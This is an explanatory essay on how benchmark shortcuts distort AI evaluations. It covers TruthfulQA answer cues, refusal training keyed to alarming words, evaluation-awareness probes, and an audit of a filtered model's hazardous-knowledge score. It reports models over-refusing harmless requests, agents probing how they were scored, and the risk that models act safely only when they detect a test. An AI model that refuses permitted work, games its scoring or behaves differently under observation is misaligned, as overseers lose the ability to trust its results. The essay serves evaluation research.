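The filtered models might also have scored low because the blocklist removed biology quizzes along with biology, leaving them less used to multiple choice. O'Brien and colleagues checked this with the train-before-test method. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on the same 98,764 multiple-choice documents, which they had also filtered with the blocklist. On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.55% (slightly above its score in the table) to 45.62%, and the weakly filtered model rose from 33.87% to 35.83%, so the gap stayed just under 10 points.

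The practice may not have taught either model much, since it lowered their MMLU scores by 2 to 3 points. But both had already trained on billions of tokens of instructions and answers, including many multiple-choice formats, so they probably had little left to learn about the format.

This evidence about pretraining is unusually direct because the researchers chose which documents each model saw. Removing the biology documents cut the above-chance score by about half, and practice with the format didn't restore it. The unfiltered model must therefore have learned facts from those documents, in addition to any exam technique.

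A failed experiment suggests that the test can still easily mislead. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents full of deliberately false biology to make them know less, but this often raised their scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological terms to use cues in the answer options. The documents may also have taught some real biology, since one version of them left basic facts unchanged.

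Removing one cue can also introduce another. For a separate test of 1,000 questions, O'Brien and colleagues asked a language model to avoid making the correct answer the longest option. If the correct answer were never the longest, a test-taker who ruled out the longest option and guessed among the other three would score 33% on average instead of 25%.

### TruthfulQA and its repairs

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Pretraining encourages this, because a model that learns to predict web text also learns to predict the errors in it. When the benchmark appeared in 2021, larger models did worse on it. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now tend to do best, and that base models score well below chatbots of similar general ability. If the scores can be trusted, training after pretraining seems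 to have made models much more truthful.

The original multiple-choice version gave each question one correct answer and four or five wrong ones, and scored each answer by its probability without showing the model a list. Other evaluators later showed all the answers together, which created a shortcut. Many of the wrong answers were paraphrases of each other, because they had been written to help grade free responses. Suppose the options for a question about swallowing watermelon seeds are "you fall ill", "you get sick", "you become unwell" and "nothing happens". Only one option can be correct, so the three that mean the same thing must all be wrong.

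*Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), by Alex Turner (who posts as TurnTrout) and Mark Kurzeja, describes a decision tree that chooses answers to TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions without using the questions themselves. The tree eliminates answers that imply another answer, looks for the odd one out, and guesses among whichever set of options is smaller. In theory, it can reach 79.6% accuracy if its rules are applied perfectly. When a Google model applied the rules in practice, it got about two thirds right, still far above chance.

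TruthfulQA's creators responded by cutting each question to two options, and also argued that models hadn't used the shortcut much. If the extra options had helped, capable models should have scored higher on the old version, but nearly all scored higher on the new one.

That comparison can detect only heavy use of the shortcut, because guessing is much easier with two options than with five. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will average 80% with two options and 68% with five. To reach 80% on the old five-option version, it would have to use cues to get half of the unknown questions right, instead of the fifth it would get by guessing. If it relied on cues less than that, it would still score lower on the old version than on the new one, and the comparison would miss the shortcut.

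Chandak and colleagues trained a model that did well even on the new version without being given the questions. But a model can do this without relying on a cue. Many answers are complete statements, so a model with the relevant factual knowledge can reject false ones without the question.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, avoided this problem by using a classifier with no world knowledge. It uses six features of an answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length and how varied its words are. After training on some of the 790 answer pairs, the classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers in other pairs, where chance is 50%.

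Negation is the most important cue. The project page for *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues point out that this is partly natural, since the right response to a question based on a misconception is often "no". Even so, a model that tends to deny things will look more truthful than it is.

They applied the same six features to 13 other benchmarks and measured the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TruthfulQA scored 0.715, and two tests of whether models can detect invented answers were worse, with higher scores. HaluEval QA, one of the two, scored 0.973, mainly because its invented answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones 2.3. A later benchmark, HaluBench, has the same flaw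 because 10,000 of its 14,900 examples come from HaluEval QA.

Namjoo and colleagues repaired TruthfulQA by repeatedly removing the pair that most strengthened the pattern, then restoring any pairs that didn't strengthen it. This left 476 pairs and an AUC of 0.528. The ranking of 14 open models stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.915. Either the models weren't relying much on these cues, or they all relied on them to a similar degree.

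Models trained on TruthfulQA pick up the cues. The researchers had a language model write 131 questions in which the false answer has the features typical of a true one, and they checked the questions by hand. A Llama model trained as a classifier on the full TruthfulQA got only 26.7% right, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have been following the misleading features. After training on the 476 cleaned pairs, it got 45.0%. The cleaning removed much of the model's reliance on those features, but it still couldn't tell true answers from false ones on these questions.

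### Refusing on alarming words

A test of refusal usually consists of harmful requests, and the model passes if it declines them. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. So would one that refuses any request containing a word such as "kill", as long as every request in the test contains such a word.

Safety evaluations can control for shortcuts by adding harmless requests that look alarming. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes XSTest, a widely used example, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses "shoot" in a question about competitive games and "liquidate assets" in one about venture capital. It also pairs requests about the same event or institution, one for a factual explanation and the other for propaganda. These pairs test whether a model refuses because of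 the topic as well as because of a word.

In a particularly clear version of this experiment, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026, *DeShortcut-Align*) gave an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters ordinary safety training by reinforcement learning. They then had a language model rewrite each of 150 harmful requests as a harmless one that kept the sensitive words but changed the purpose, for example from attacking a computer system to defending it.

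| Training | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless twins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 98.67% | 94.67% |
| Training that included harmless twins | 98.00% | 32.67% |

The two models look equally good on the harmful requests alone. With harmful and harmless requests weighted equally, the ordinary model made the right decision 52% of the time, compared with about 83% for the other model and 50% for a program that always refuses. The ordinary model's near-perfect safety score therefore shows almost no ability to tell a harmful purpose from a harmless one.

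The second model's improvement might be partly specific to this test, because the same method produced both its training examples and the twins. But the model also refused only 29% of XSTest's safe prompts, instead of 70%, and other people wrote those prompts. Human reviewers judged nearly all of a sample of the twins to be harmless, so badly written twins didn't cause the refusals.

The shortcut doesn't seem to come from pretraining. Before the safety training, the model refused none of XSTest's safe prompts, but it also handled fewer than half of the harmful requests on the main benchmarks safely. Liu and colleagues found that refusals of harmless requests kept rising during training even after the reward was close to its maximum.

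Their explanation is that training runs out of reasons to correct the model. In the method they used, the program compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those with higher rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If all four responses to a harmful request are refusals and each earns a reward of 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that prompt. A model that follows the rule "refuse if the word appears" then earns the same reward as one that understands harm. Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that contains the same word makes their rewards differ, because the rule earns a low reward on the harmless half of the prompts.

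The cue can be even less relevant than an alarming word. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that safety training can make models refuse harmless phrases that happened to accompany harmful requests, such as a request for the steps to retrieve documents from an office "legally and securely". The models refused less often when researchers reworded such phrases to be less similar to the harmful training examples. This is the same kind of test as trimming a long answer option, and it shows that the wording itself caused many of the refusals.

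Harmless requests that contain alarming words test only whether a model refuses when it shouldn't. A model that relies on those words is also likely to accept harmful requests that don't contain them. To test for both errors, evaluators need four groups of requests: harmful and harmless, each with and without alarming words. A model that judges purpose will respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, whether the wording is alarming or mild.

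### Recognizing a test

In the examples so far, a feature of the question affects the answer. A model could also use signs that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model with this ability could behave well only when it detects a test. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had tried to find out how it was scored.

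Researchers often look for evaluation awareness by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They give the model benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, and check whether the probe can separate the two. If it can, the model may represent the difference between a test and ordinary use, or the probe may be detecting only the format, since benchmark questions have lettered options and a rigid layout and chat messages usually don't.

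Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a two-by-two design to separate a prompt's purpose from its format. Two probes classified prompts as tests or not from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The first was trained as usual, on benchmark questions and casual messages of similar length. The second was also trained on casual text from a test and on user messages rewritten as benchmark questions, so format no longer revealed purpose. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

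| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Usual training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Test | Structured | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Messages from chatbot users | Use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as test questions | Use | Structured | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's classifications matched the format of the messages almost perfectly, regardless of their purpose. When Devbunova rewrote messages in an academic tone without a test layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so formal language wasn't the cue. A high score for such a probe is therefore poor evidence that a model can detect when it is being tested.

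The paired probe is harder to interpret. Devbunova concludes that it learned the real difference between testing and use, but the opening line of a dialogue gives little sign that it comes from a test. The probe's 100% score on such lines suggests that it may have learned to recognize the collections the prompts came from. DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten the user messages, for instance, and might have left traces in their style. Devbunova tested this probe on new prompts from the same four collections, so the experiment can't rule this out. A better check would use prompts from collections that weren't used to train the probe.

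The labels are also debatable. A user message rewritten as a four-option question looks like a test, and a model has no information about where it came from. Calling it a test is a mistake only if the researcher wants to separate purpose from format. A model that recognized tests only by their layout could still behave differently in them.

Several studies do find evaluation awareness. Devbunova describes one by Needham and colleagues, in which leading models classified transcripts as tests or real use with an AUC of about 0.83, versus about 0.92 for people. The models gave the classifications themselves, so the result doesn't depend on a probe, but they too could have relied on format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a signal in the internal activity of every model it tested, with a best AUC above 0.7. The signal was already present in base versions of Olmo, and training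 on sample conversations strengthened it.

A signal in base models makes sense, since recognizing an exam page helps a model predict what comes next. Pretraining could therefore teach a model to recognize tests without any training on evaluations. But a base model may use this information only to continue the text.

For safety, whether a model behaves differently in a test matters more than whether it detects one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that open models detect contexts that resemble tests and that this measurably affects how safely they behave. But six ways of measuring awareness hardly agreed, so a model that scores high on one may score low on another. The study recommends rewriting test prompts as ordinary requests, varying the templates, and including control changes that should make no difference.

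Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave either better or worse than usual. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models are more likely to comply with a prompt when their written reasoning treats it as a test of capability. A model that complies because it takes a harmful request for an exercise would look more dangerous in the test than in use. A single figure for how often a model mentions being tested would combine such cases with ones in which it behaves better than usual.

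These findings are compatible with Devbunova's, which don't rule out awareness. Her two probes classified none of 920 prompts from safety benchmarks as tests, whereas earlier probes by Nguyen and colleagues had consistently flagged such benchmarks. A probe's classifications evidently depend heavily on its training examples. Comparing a model's behavior on the same task in different settings avoids this problem, and it works even when researchers can't see the model's internal activity.

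### Auditing a safety score

The checks from human testing and AI benchmarks can be combined into a short audit. In an invented example, a developer has filtered a hazardous subject out of a model's pretraining data. The model scores 46% on 1,000 four-option questions about the subject, and a similar model trained on unfiltered data scores 64%. Correcting for guessing reduces the filtered model's 46% to 28%, the share of answers it would know if it guessed at random on the rest.

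1. **Decide in advance what would count as unsafe.** The developer sets a limit of 20% known answers. The more serious mistake would be to overlook real knowledge, so the audit must look for hidden knowledge as well as shortcuts.
2. **Score some simple rules.** Always picking the longest option gets 40%. The filtered model's 46% could therefore come largely from cues.
3. **Sort the questions with other models.** Three other models see only the options, and all of them get 300 questions right. The filtered model scores 67% on those 300 and 37% on the other 700. Corrected for guessing, 37% becomes 0.16.
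4. **Change the cue while showing the question.** The developer shortens the right answer and lengthens a wrong one in the 300 flagged questions. The filtered model drops from 67% to 45%, while the unfiltered model only drops from 80% to 77%. The edits didn't make the questions much harder for a model that knows the subject, so the filtered model was relying on length.
5. **Remove the options from all 1,000 questions.** The filtered model writes correct answers to 60 of the flagged questions and 98 of the others, or 15.8% in total. Including the flagged questions matters, because the model may know some of their answers.
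6. **Give both models the same practice.** After training on harmless multiple-choice questions, the filtered model rises from 37% to 38% on the 700 questions, and the unfiltered model from 57% to 58%. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.
7. **Disguise the test.** The developer puts the questions into ordinary user requests, and the filtered model answers 17% correctly. That is close to 15.8%, so there is no sign that it withholds knowledge when the prompt looks like a test. It might still recognize the disguised version.

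For a refusal test, harmless twins and mildly worded harmful requests would replace steps 3 to 5.

In this example, three estimates of the model's knowledge fall between 15.8% and 17%. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the free answers is a little over 2 percentage points, so the model is probably below the developer's limit of 20%. Its original score was well above that limit.
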